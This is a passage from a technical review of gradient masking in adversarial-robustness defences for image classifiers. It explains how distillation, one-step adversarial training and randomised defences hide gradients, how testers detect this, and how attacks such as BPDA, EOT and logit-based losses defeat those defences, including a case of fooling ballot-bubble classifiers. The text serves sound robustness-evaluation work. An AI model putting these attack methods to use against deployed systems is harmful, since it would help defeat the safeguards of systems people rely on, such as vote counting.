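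Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by T before computing the gradient. Dividing by a positive number does not change which logit is highest, so the attacked network gives the same answers as the deployed one. With this change and a simpler rule for choosing pixels, the attack produced the class they wanted on 96.4% of digit images, changing about 36 pixels on average. Against an undistilled network, the same attack succeeded on only 86% of images and needed 45 pixels. They warn that the comparison is not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but they found no sign that distillation helped.

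The original attack also failed for a reason other than zero gradients. One version of JSMA takes its gradients from the logits, before the softmax, so they do not vanish. That version still failed because it gives changes in all the logits equal importance. If changing a pixel raises the target class's logit by 10 and the least likely class's by 15, the attack rejects the pixel, even though the least likely class has almost no chance of winning either way. Distillation makes such irrelevant differences about 100 times larger.

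*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* then introduced three new attacks, one each for L2, L∞ and the number of pixels changed. They use the gap between the target class's logit and the highest other logit, so their gradient doesn't pass through the softmax. All three succeeded on every image against distilled networks for both datasets. Raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 steeply reduced JSMA's success rate without making the networks more robust, since the average L2 change needed on handwritten digits stayed about the same (its correlation with temperature was −0.05).

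The paper concludes that distillation adds almost no value. Its measurements support that more clearly for digits than for CIFAR-10. The average L2 change for a randomly chosen target class rose from 1.76 to 2.2 for digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase of about 80% is not negligible, but it is far less protection than the original success rates suggested.

Attacks that avoided the distilled network's gradient also worked. Papernot and colleagues ran FGSM on a substitute network and found that the resulting adversarial examples fooled distilled networks at every temperature they tried, while FGSM on the distilled network itself failed. The group included four of the five people who had proposed the defence. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* counts distillation as an example of gradient masking, although it mentions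 a later version meant to address the numerical instabilities.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that FGSM still failed after the logits were divided by T, and offers no explanation. This is puzzling because the division should have fixed FGSM too if saturation were the whole problem. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later claimed that much simpler attacks than the 2016 ones, including a targeted gradient-sign method, get past distillation.

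### Masking that nobody designed

Distillation was intended to shrink gradients, but adversarial training, which aims to remove the errors themselves, can also mask gradients if the attack used in training is too weak. Tramèr and colleagues found this in Inception v3, a classifier for full-sized photographs that an earlier team had trained against a one-step attack. The attack is a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

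Adversarial training with a one-step attack minimises the loss at the point the attack reaches. The network can achieve a low loss there by classifying every point within the perturbation budget correctly. It can also do so by bending the loss surface near the training images, so that the gradient leads the attack to a point the network classifies correctly. This is possible because the attack uses the network's own gradient, so changing the weights can weaken the attack as well as improve the network's accuracy on attacked images. Nothing in the training procedure favours the first solution over the second.

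The bend can be tiny. On the straight line from (1.0, 0.5) towards (0.5, 1.0), the original small classifier has a score of 2 − 5t, where t is how far each input has moved. Now add a ripple:

score = 2 − 5t + 0.1 · sin(100t)

The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.1, and at t = 0.5 the score is still about −0.5, so the network's answer is still wrong. But the slope at t = 0 has changed from −5 to +5. An attacker who follows the slope to lower the score will move in the opposite direction, to t = −0.5, where the score is about 4.5 and the answer is correct by a wide margin.

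Tramèr and colleagues attacked the trained network and an ordinary Inception v3 on 10,000 photographs, with an L∞ budget of 16/256. The table shows the share of images each network got wrong, with results for the full test set in the first row.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Network trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One gradient step, computed on another network (Inception v4) | 43.8% | 36.3% |
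| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| A random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

After training, the network appeared almost robust to the one-step attack, with an error of 26.6%. Spending half the perturbation budget on a random step before computing the gradient raised the error to 64.8%. This was also higher than the error from two gradient steps, so for this network the gradient at the original image was a less effective first step than a random direction. The effect was milder in a second network, Inception ResNet v2, where the random step raised the error from 21.4% to 37.5%, but two gradient steps raised it slightly more, to 41.6%.

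The trained network's gradients had not vanished, but they were a poor guide to where its errors were. Their average norm was 0.17, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary network. In a sample of 500 photographs, for budgets of 10/256 and above, Tramèr and colleagues found no adversarial direction aligned with the gradient for about 80% of the images. For most of the rest, they found 90 or more separate ones.

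The network had learned to make the attack produce weak examples, rather than just memorising the kind of attack it saw in training. One-step examples computed on it were weak against other networks too, producing a 31.1% error on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples computed on the ordinary network.

Adding the random step to the training attack did not solve this. A digit classifier trained that way kept more than 90% accuracy against the same attack but only 18.0% against 20 steps of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues had more success with ensemble adversarial training, which includes examples computed on other, frozen networks. Training cannot change those networks, so it cannot weaken the examples computed on them. For Inception v3, the worst error under transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to about 34%. The gradients also became more useful, since two gradient steps once again worked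 better than a random step followed by one gradient step. But the network still lacked white-box robustness, as white-box attacks with a random step or several gradient steps caused about as many errors as before.

Adversarial training sometimes bends the loss surface, but *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) found that it can also make the surface much flatter, so that simple attacks work about as well as complicated ones. This is consistent with Athalye and colleagues finding no signs of masking in a PGD-trained network. Researchers dispute whether many-step training reliably prevents masking. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) argues that networks trained this way can still settle into the same false solution.

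### Zero, wrong, or right only nearby

A gradient can be useless in several ways, and an attacker has to deal with each differently. A zero gradient gives no direction, so the attack returns the input it started with, as happens with the multiplied score and the fully rounded inputs. A tester who looks at the perturbation can therefore see that something is wrong.

A gradient is wrong when it differs from the derivative of the function that produces the system's answer. It may come from a different random draw, from the network without its preprocessing, or from a calculation that lost one of its branches, as in the example where only the first input was rounded. The attack still uses its full budget and returns a changed input, so its output looks normal. A larger budget or more steps may not help, because the attack is optimizing the wrong function.

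In the ripple example, by contrast, the gradient is mathematically correct. Moving to t = 0.001 raises the score by 0.005, as the slope of +5 predicts. But by t = 0.02 the score is already below its starting value, and the attacker's budget extends to 0.5. Athalye and colleagues describe this kind of learned masking as gradients that point the wrong way. The gradient does not point toward the nearest error, but the derivative is correct, so checking the gradient code for bugs would find nothing. Checking for a zero gradient would not help either. That check would have flagged the distilled networks, but not the Inception network trained on one-step attacks, whose gradients were larger than normal.

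## Testing whether gradients are masked

Checking the gradient itself for masking takes the least computation, so those checks come first. Comparing one attack with another takes more computation, but it can also reveal a gradient that is mathematically correct yet leads the attack away from the network's errors.

### Norms and exact zeros

The tester computes the input gradient of the loss for a sample of test images, using the whole deployed system and the same arithmetic as the attack. For each image, the tester records the L2 norm of the gradient and the share of its entries that are exactly zero, infinite or invalid.

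FGSM and L∞ PGD cannot move a coordinate whose gradient entry is zero, so the share of zero entries is the share of the input that the attack does not change. For the small classifier with its score multiplied by 100, that share is 100%. The gradient's norm is less informative because these attacks use only the signs of the entries. Even with a norm of 10⁻³⁰, FGSM takes a full-sized step in the right direction if the signs are correct. Such a small norm is a warning sign mainly because rounding may already have turned many entries into zeros.

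If there are many zeros, the tester can take the gradient of the logits instead of the loss. At (1.0, 0.5) the multiplied score has a gradient of (300, −200) even though the stored loss gradient is zero, so the problem must be in the step from score to loss. Zeros can also be harmless. A system that crops every image to its centre has a zero gradient at the border because the border pixels have no effect. To tell the two cases apart, the tester can change the pixels with zero gradients by a large amount and see whether the output changes.

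A gradient can have a normal size and still be wrong, so the next check compares it with what the system does.

### Finite differences

The gradient predicts how fast the loss changes in every direction. For a direction v of length 1, the predicted slope is the dot product v·∇L, called the directional derivative. The tester can also measure the slope by running the system at two points, a distance η on either side of the input:

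slope ≈ (L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)) / 2η

The measurement uses only forward passes, so a fault in backpropagation does not affect it. Suppose an outside program copies the first input of the original small classifier, so the software library returns a gradient of (0, 0.24) instead of (−0.36, 0.24). Along v = (1, 0), the predicted slope is 0. With η = 0.01, the two losses are 0.1234 and 0.1306, so the measured slope is −0.36, and the mismatch with the predicted slope reveals the fault.

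What the check can catch depends on the step size. In the ripple example, where the score along a line is 2 − 5t + 0.1 · sin(100t), the computed slope at t = 0 is +5. The measured slope of the score changes with η:

| Step η | Measured slope |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | +4.98 |
| 0.01 | +3.41 |
| 0.1 | −5.54 |
| 0.5 | −5.05 |

At the scale of the attacker's budget, 0.5, the slope has the opposite sign to the gradient, so a tester who tried only η = 0.001 would wrongly conclude that the gradient is fine. Rounding causes the same problem. If a stage rounds the first input of the small classifier to the nearest 0.5, a step of 0.01 along that input gives a measured slope of 0, which matches the gradient, but a step of 0.3 crosses a jump on each side and gives −0.74.

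The tester should try several step sizes, from very small up to the full perturbation budget. A mismatch between the change in loss that the gradient predicts and the measured change usually means a software fault if it appears at small steps. A mismatch only at large steps is harder to interpret, because the loss also curves in deep networks whose gradients are not masked.

In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) used both checks to argue that their defence does not mask gradients. DRIFT places a set of small learned filters in front of a frozen image classifier and chooses among them at random. The filters are trained so that gradients computed through different filters point in different directions. On ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier, the median gradient norm was 1.67, and 90% of the values lay between 0.44 and 5.72. This is good evidence against vanishing and exploding gradients.

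For the finite differences, Guesmi and Shafique drew 10 random directions per image, used step sizes η of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and kept the random filter choices the same for both points of each pair. Any random defence needs this last precaution. At η = 0.01, if two losses differed by 0.1 only because the draws differed, dividing by 2η = 0.02 would add an error of 5 to the measured slope. The median mismatch between the predicted and measured slopes was between 0.005 and 0.008, which they take as a sign that the gradients are informative.

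That mismatch is small compared with the gradient's norm, but at least as large as a typical slope being tested. A random direction in a space with n dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so the slope along it is typically about the norm divided by √n. At this classifier's usual input size, 224 × 224 pixels with three colours, √n is about 388, so a norm of 1.67 gives a typical slope of about 0.004. If the software had returned zero for every entry of the gradient, the mismatch would also have been about 0.004, and the check would have looked just as good.

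Reporting the mismatch as a fraction of the typical slope would avoid this. A tester can also measure the slope along the gradient's direction, where the predicted slope is the gradient's norm. Measuring only in that direction is not enough, because a gradient of (0, 0.24) gives the correct slope for the second input but omits the slope for the first.

The steps in the DRIFT check were also short. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 4/255 can move such an image by up to 6.1 in L2, about 600 times the largest η. The paper's plot of the loss surface looks smooth and nearly flat, but it extends only 3/255 from the image along two random directions of length 1.

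Finally, the check used a gradient that treated the filters as if they passed the image through unchanged, although the filters are differentiable and a better gradient was available. On this classifier, PGD left an accuracy of 64.17% with that approximation and 56.74% without it. The finite-difference results therefore do not rule out gradient masking in DRIFT, though none of this proves it.

### One step against many

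Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients, all of them results that a working attack should not produce. The easiest to check is whether FGSM, a one-step attack, finds more errors than PGD, a many-step attack. PGD should find at least as many, so if it finds fewer, it has probably become stuck.

Evaluators should compare FGSM and PGD image by image, because FGSM can break some images that PGD misses even if it breaks fewer overall. Such images are not always a sign of masking, since a poorly chosen step size can also make PGD fail. Finding none is weak evidence against masking if the two attacks tie, as they do when the gradient is zero everywhere.

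The test also assumes that the attack optimises what the tester measures. *Fluently Lying*, by Kang and Baek (2026), describes a case where it did not. They attacked EMS-YOLO, an object detector built from spiking neurons, which emit a pulse when an accumulated signal crosses a threshold. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, 10 steps of PGD lowered the detector's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, by 92.0%. A stronger 100-step version lowered it by only 89.4%.

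Kang and Baek acknowledge that this resembles obfuscated gradients, but they conclude that the gradients are informative, partly because the attack removed steadily more detections as the number of steps increased. This is a good argument, because the attack minimises the sum of the detector's confidence scores, not its precision. The stronger attack was better at lowering those scores, and it removed 89.0% of the detections, compared with 29.0% for the 10-step attack. The weaker attack left many confident detections in the wrong places, which happened to hurt precision slightly more.

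The transfer attacks are much weaker evidence against masking. Changes computed on other detectors barely affected EMS-YOLO, and changes computed on EMS-YOLO barely affected the others. These failures don't rule out masking, although a transfer attack that beat a white-box attack would have been a sign of it. The attacks may have failed because the models are too different, which is quite likely when only one of them meets all the constraints of the special hardware it was designed for.

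Kang and Baek also modified PGD to disturb the neurons' accumulated signals. This raised the damage to EMS-YOLO from 92.0% to 94.4% but made no measurable difference to three other spiking detectors. The result suggests that the gradient carries some information but that standard PGD had not found the worst case. They did not run a query-based attack, which would have tested their conclusion more directly.

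### Raising the budget until the answer is known

A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so true robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows. Athalye and colleagues expect a much larger budget to give a much higher success rate. An accuracy curve that flattens well above zero, or turns upwards, suggests that the attack is failing. In the ripple example, doubling FGSM's budget from 0.5 to 1 raises the final score from about 4.5 to about 7, even further from the error.

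At a large enough budget, the tester knows in advance how well the attack should do. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, because no pixel value is more than 0.5 away from 0.5. A fixed classifier gives that grey image a single label, which is correct for the images of at most one class. Its robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 therefore can't be higher than the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common, the limit is 10%.

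The limit also holds for a randomized classifier if accuracy is averaged over its random draws. Its answers to the grey image may vary, but their distribution doesn't depend on which image the attacker started from. In L2, the attacker needs a budget of 0.5 × √3072, or about 27.7, to be sure of reaching mid-grey from any CIFAR-10 image. At an L∞ budget of 1, the attacker can turn any image into any other, so a deterministic classifier that gives at least two different answers has a robust accuracy of zero.

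If PGD leaves 30% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5, at least 20% of the images must have an adversarial example that PGD missed. Before attributing this to masked gradients, the tester should check that the attack's steps could add up to ε. Twenty steps of 2/255 move a pixel by at most 40/255, so the step size has to grow with ε.

Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. At ε = 0.5, an attack can change each pixel by half its range, so it needs only a roughly correct direction. It may reduce accuracy to 0% there and still miss most of the errors at ε = 8/255.

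### Random search

Athalye and colleagues suggest sampling 100,000 or more random points within the budget around each image. Random sampling should not find an adversarial example where a gradient attack finds none. PGD finds no adversarial examples on the small classifier with the multiplied score, but 100 random points have an 88% chance of including at least one, and 100,000 would include about 2,000.

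Real images have far more dimensions, and random search becomes much weaker as the number of dimensions grows. For a linear score on a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 inputs and weights of equal magnitude, the gradient attack shifts every input in the harmful direction, so the effects add up, while random shifts mostly cancel. The gradient attack moves the score by 96 times the standard deviation of the score change from uniformly random shifts. The best of 100,000 random attempts typically reaches a little over 4 standard deviations, about 1/22 of the gradient attack's effect.

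So even one error found by random search is strong evidence against the gradient attack, but finding none is almost no evidence that the attack works.

### Black-box attacks

If a black-box attack finds errors that the white-box attack missed, the white-box attack was not using its extra access well. The tester can use a transfer attack or an attack that queries the model. Among the query attacks, SPSA estimates the gradient from pairs of outputs, and Square Attack tries random changes to the input and keeps the useful ones.

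A kernel machine scores an input by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used SPSA to check the surprising result that these models, without adversarial training, often withstood attacks better than neural networks did. On KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, one kernel machine kept 73.4% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 40/255, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained convolutional network.

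SPSA revealed signs of masking only in the Laplacian random-feature classifier, where it lowered accuracy substantially below the white-box result. A random-feature classifier approximates a kernel machine with many random waves. In the Laplacian version, the wave frequencies come from a heavy-tailed distribution, so some waves oscillate extremely fast. Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to these fast waves.

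As in the ripple example, a fast wave can dominate the gradient while hardly affecting the answer. SPSA compares outputs at separate points, so the wave has little effect on the estimate if the distance between them is longer than the wavelength. The budget test also suggested masking here, since one Laplacian classifier stayed highly accurate under white-box attacks even at very large budgets.

The finding of masking is sound because SPSA produced errors that the white-box attacks had missed. The conclusion about the other models is less well supported. Yadav and colleagues write that Gaussian random-feature classifiers have no gradient masking because their accuracy was consistently higher under SPSA than under PGD, but this shows only that SPSA was the weaker attack.

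Both attacks could also fail for the same reason. All of the image attacks used the cross-entropy loss, so a saturated softmax would disable them together. The small classifier with the multiplied score has a stored loss of zero at every point near (1.0, 0.5), so SPSA would measure a slope of zero there, as PGD does. Yadav and colleagues note that their main attacks were tuned for neural networks and may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines, but they think this unlikely because they expect kernel machines to have smooth loss surfaces.

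### A defence that passes

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a module to adversarially trained networks that rescales their activations. A soft mask, computed with random noise, determines how strongly the module rescales each channel. To check for obfuscated gradients, they ran three of the five comparisons. PGD grew stronger with more steps and with larger budgets, and Square Attack was weaker than the white-box attacks. They concluded that the module does not rely on obfuscated gradients.

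Their accuracy figures point the other way. These are for ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Network | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 47.51% | 44.28% | 3.2 |
| With the module, using a hard on/off mask | 50.10% | 46.83% | 3.3 |
| With the module, using the noisy soft mask | 57.01% | 47.28% | 9.7 |

The full module appears to add 9.5 points of robust accuracy under PGD, but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. Replacing the hard mask with the noisy one adds nearly 7 points under PGD, but less than half a point under AutoAttack. Most of the noisy mask's gain under PGD therefore seems to come from PGD failing to find adversarial examples rather than from added robustness.

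The three comparisons could not detect this, because PGD still improved with more steps and larger budgets, even though it remained much weaker than the best attack. The largest budget tested, 64/255, is only about half of what is needed for the mid-grey argument. If the noise stays on during use, a proper test would average the gradient over random draws of the noise, but Gonçalves and colleagues report no such attack. The 3-point gain under AutoAttack may still be real.

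Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs might not cover every case of masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objects that researchers had begun to treat the signs as a sufficient test. It studies defences that inject random noise into a network, and presents a counterexample that passes the checklist even though its apparent robustness comes mainly from obfuscated gradients.

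The five signs compare attacks with one another, so they cannot detect a weakness that all the attacks share. Suppose a network classifies 100 images correctly. PGD breaks 50 of them, FGSM breaks 45 of those 50, a black-box attack breaks 40 of those 50, and random search breaks none. At a large budget, PGD breaks all 100. These results show none of the five signs, but another 30 images may have adversarial examples at the original budget that all four attacks missed. In that case, the true robust accuracy is 20% rather than 50%. Detecting such a weakness requires an attack designed for the suspected cause, such as EOT for a defence that uses noise.

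Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, look inside the attack run instead of only comparing final accuracies. They propose six indicators that software can compute automatically:

- **Unavailable gradients.** The gradient is zero or undefined.
- **Unstable predictions.** The same input gets different outputs on different runs.
- **Silent success.** The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a later point that the model classifies correctly.
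- **Incomplete optimisation.** The loss was still improving when the attack stopped.
- **Transfer failure.** The attack succeeds on the model it was computed on, but not on the defended system.
- **Unconstrained failure.** The attack fails even without a limit on the perturbation.

Silent success and incomplete optimisation can occur in a network with good gradients, so these indicators also catch mistakes in the attack that are unrelated to masking. The tester can use them to fix the attack, by adding steps if it ends too early or including the defence if it fails only on the defended system. But an attack can converge smoothly to a poor local peak without triggering any of the indicators.

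### Why a pass counts for less than a failure

If random search or a black-box attack finds an adversarial example that PGD missed, that example proves that PGD failed. If PGD leaves 30% accuracy at the mid-grey budget, the accuracy alone proves that it missed some adversarial examples. In both cases the reported robust accuracy is too high, whether the cause is masking, a bug or a poor step size. Passing a test shows only that one kind of failure did not appear, and a defence can still mask its gradient in a way that the test cannot detect.

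Suppose, for illustration, that half of all new defences mask their gradients, and that a test flags 60% of those that do and 5% of those that don't. A defence that the test flags then has about a 92% chance of masking its gradients, and one that it doesn't flag still has about a 30% chance.

Passing several tests further lowers the chance that gradients are masked, but by less than if the tests were independent, because they miss some of the same kinds of masking. For example, SPSA and PGD can both miss masking caused by a saturated softmax. A pass is even less informative if developers adjusted the defence until it passed, because they have in effect selected for masking that the tests can't detect.

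## Rebuilding a usable gradient

An attacker who suspects masked gradients can either repair the gradient or use an attack that doesn't need it. The right repair depends on what is masking the gradient, and each repair can fail in a different way.

| What spoils the gradient | Repair | How the repair can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A component with no slope, such as rounding | BPDA: a smooth stand-in on the backward pass | The stand-in behaves unlike the component |
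| Random draws | EOT: average the gradient over draws | Too few draws |
| Ripples or jumps much narrower than the budget | Average the gradient over nearby points | Points too close together, or too few |
| A long chain of computation | Reparameterisation: search only among inputs that the chain leaves alone | The real chain changes them after all |
| A saturated softmax | A loss based on logits | The loss does not match the attacker's goal |

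### A stand-in for a component without a slope

Suppose a component g processes the input before the network f, so the system computes F(x) = f(g(x)). The chain rule gives

∇F(x) = J_g(x)ᵀ ∇f(g(x))

where J_g, the Jacobian of g, holds the slope of each of its outputs with respect to each input. For a rounding step, J_g is zero almost everywhere, and so is the product. Athalye and colleagues replace it with the Jacobian of a smooth function h whose outputs resemble those of g:

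∇F(x) ≈ J_h(x)ᵀ ∇f(g(x))

In this method, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker runs the real g forwards and uses h only to compute the gradient. Many defences clean up an image without changing it much, so h can be the identity function, which returns its input. The attacker then computes the gradient of f at g(x) and uses it to update x.

When a stage that rounds each input to the nearest 0.5 precedes the small classifier, the true gradient at (1.0, 0.5) is (0, 0), while the identity stand-in gives (−0.36, 0.24). A step of 0.5 along the signs of the stand-in gradient leads to (0.5, 1.0). Rounding leaves this point unchanged, so the real system gives it a score of −0.5 and misclassifies it.

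Smaller steps show why the forward pass needs the real component. After two steps of 0.1, the attacker is at (0.8, 0.7), which rounds back to (1.0, 0.5), so the score is unchanged. The third step, to (0.7, 0.8), rounds to (0.5, 1.0), and the system makes an error. Without rounding, the score at (0.7, 0.8) would still be 0.5, so an attacker who also used the stand-in on the forward pass would miss the error. (Rounding makes this input easier to attack, since a change just over 0.25 is enough, compared with 0.4 without rounding.) Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in on both passes was completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another.

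The identity is a poor stand-in for a component that rearranges its input. Suppose the stage swaps the two inputs before rounding them. The input (0.5, 1.0) has a score of 2, and the identity stand-in leads the attacker to (0, 1.5), where the score rises to 4.5. A stand-in that swaps without rounding leads the attacker in the correct direction, to (1.0, 0.5), where the system errs. A tester can detect a bad stand-in by comparing its gradient with finite differences over steps long enough to cross the jumps. If the component is in fact differentiable, its own gradient may work better than a stand-in's, as it did against DRIFT.

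Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Attacking it required a stand-in specific to this encoding, so Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from zero to one with a gradual ramp on the backward pass. At an L∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) on CIFAR-10, the defence's designers had measured 50% accuracy without adversarial training, and BPDA reduced this to 0%.

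With adversarial training added, the designers had measured 80% accuracy under attack. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The designers had trained the network against their own weaker attack, so it had not learned to resist BPDA.

### Averaging over random draws

Expectation over transformation, or EOT, attacks the average behaviour of a randomised system. If f_r is the system's output for random draw r, then

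∇ E[f_r(x)] = E[∇f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f_rᵢ(x)

where the attacker makes n independent draws r₁, …, rₙ at each step. For the small classifier that swaps its inputs half the time, the loss gradient at (0.4, 0.4) is about (−1.2, 0.8) without the swap and (0.8, −1.2) with it. The average is (−0.2, −0.2), which tells the attacker to lower both inputs, and that fools the system on every draw.

The number of draws matters because the average gradient can be much smaller than the noise around it. Suppose one gradient entry has a mean of 0.1 and a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw has the right sign 54% of the time. Averaging n draws divides the standard deviation by √n, so 20 draws give the right sign 67% of the time and 400 draws 98%. A tester who reports an EOT attack with 10 or 20 draws should check whether more draws lower the model's accuracy further.

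EOT also needs to keep sampling new random transformations instead of reusing a fixed set. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization" tested its random resizing and padding defence against an attack on a small set of fixed resizing patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy. It dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" found that the fixed-pattern attack had overfitted, and that EOT over the full distribution reduced accuracy to 0%.

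Some defences, such as image quilting, need both repairs. Quilting randomly rebuilds a picture from patches of clean images and has no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues drew many quilted versions of the picture and replaced quilting with the identity function when computing the gradient for each.

Averaging can also help when the system is deterministic but the slope at a point is accurate only very close to that point. In the ripple example, the slope is +5 at t = 0 but ranges from −15 to +5 along the line. If the attacker samples points around t = 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the slopes at those points average about −5, which leads the attacker towards the error.

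In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to k-winners-take-all, a defence designed to invalidate the gradient. Each layer keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept and make the logits jump. The designers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an adversarially trained version at a perturbation budget of 8/255. During 400 steps of ordinary PGD, the loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find errors only by chance. Tramèr and colleagues then estimated the average gradient around each point from 20,000 random perturbations about as large as the budget. With this estimate, 100 steps of the attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

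### Going around a long computation

When a defence cleans the input in many passes, an attacker can sometimes avoid differentiating through them by reparameterising the input as x = h(z). The function h must be differentiable, and the cleaning stage g must not change the outputs of h, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The system then computes f(h(z)), and the attacker can follow the gradient with respect to z.

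Suppose 50 passes in front of the small classifier move every input onto the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, and their combined gradient is numerically useless. The passes don't move points already on the line, so the attacker can set h(z) = (z, 1.5 − z). The score is then 3z − 2(1.5 − z) = 5z − 3. Lowering z from 1.0 to 0.5 moves the input from (1.0, 0.5) to (0.5, 1.0) and the score from 2 to −0.5.

Defense-GAN, a defence for handwritten digits, shows how this can go wrong. It replaces each input with the closest image that its generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into an image, can produce. Athalye and colleagues searched directly for generated images that were close to the original and misclassified. They always found one, with an average change 1.46 times as large as an undefended network required. But these images failed against the full defence, because its search for the closest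 image is imperfect and replaced even generated images with different ones. BPDA worked better but still left the defence with 55% accuracy.

### Attacking logits instead of probabilities

A saturated softmax has a simpler repair, because the logits still have useful gradients. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇L = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ∇zᵢ

If the computer stores the true class's probability p_y as exactly one and the others as zero, every term vanishes, however large the logit gradients are. Carlini and Wagner's margin loss leaves out the probabilities:

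margin loss = max_{i≠y} zᵢ − z_y

The margin loss is positive when another class has the highest logit and negative when the network is right. For the small classifier with its score multiplied by 100, this loss is the negative of the score, up to a constant factor. Its gradient points along (−300, 200), and FGSM works again.

The margin loss still grows when someone multiplies the logits, and Croce and Hein note that an extreme enough scale could mask its gradient too. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss divides by another gap between logits:

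DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z_π₁ − z_π₃)

Here z_π₁ and z_π₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 8, 5, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, the margin loss is −3 and the DLR loss is −3/7, or about −0.43. Multiplying the logits by 100 changes the margin loss to −300 and makes the wrong classes' probabilities too small for 32-bit arithmetic, but the DLR loss stays the same.

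In Croce and Hein's tests, the choice of loss sometimes mattered most. One CIFAR-10 network classified 81.30% of unchanged images correctly. Their improved PGD reduced its accuracy to 79.67% with cross-entropy and to 44.50% with DLR. The same attack reduced average accuracy across 43 networks to 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR.

Cross-entropy sometimes works better than DLR, though. In a separate comparison, it reduced accuracy further than DLR did on all nine randomised models. Croce and Hein explain that raising the cross-entropy loss lowers the system's confidence in the right answer. That helps against a randomised system, where an input just across the decision boundary may still be classified correctly on the next random draw.

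### Ballot readers with zero gradients

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found saturated softmaxes in undefended networks. The networks performed a task done by machines that count paper ballots in the United States, which is to classify each bubble next to a candidate's name as marked or blank. In their scenario, a compromised printer adds a faint pattern to blank bubbles so that the machine reads them as votes. They consider white-box access realistic because the voluntary federal guidelines require vendors to publish how their machines classify marks. As far as they know, no real machine uses their models.

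They trained six classifiers, from a linear model to two vision transformers, on 40-by-50-pixel greyscale images. One training set held 42,679 clearly blank or filled bubbles, and a larger one added 423,703 artificial borderline marks. They then ran 20 steps of PGD on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles. For ResNet-20 trained on the clear bubbles, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero on all 1,000 images. For a small three-layer convolutional network, it was zero on all 500 marked bubbles but on none of the blank ones. The linear model had no zero gradients.

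Mahmood and colleagues traced the zeros to floating-point limits by redoing the last layer's calculation by hand. For one borderline mark, the logits were 49.2 and −48.6, so the second class should have had a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. 32-bit numbers start to lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸, and the calculation returned zero. The stored probabilities were (1, 0), the same as the correct label. The gradient with respect to the logits is the difference between the probabilities and the label, so it was (0, 0), and backpropagation carried the zeros to the input. A similar-looking mark had logits of 18.5 and −18.1. Its second probability was about 10⁻¹⁶, which the computer could store, so its gradient was nonzero.

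The software library PyTorch defaults to a less precise number format on Nvidia chips, which can make such zeros more common, but they also occur in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Starting the attack from a random point does not reliably help, because the gradient may be zero there too.

Mahmood and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a modified DLR loss. With only two classes there is no third-largest logit, so they kept the numerator and dropped the denominator, which leaves the margin loss. It no longer has DLR's protection against rescaling, but it worked on these networks. The table shows robust accuracy under Croce and Hein's version of PGD with each loss:

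| Network and training set | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, with borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| | Modified DLR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Modified DLR | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, with borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
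| | Modified DLR | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |

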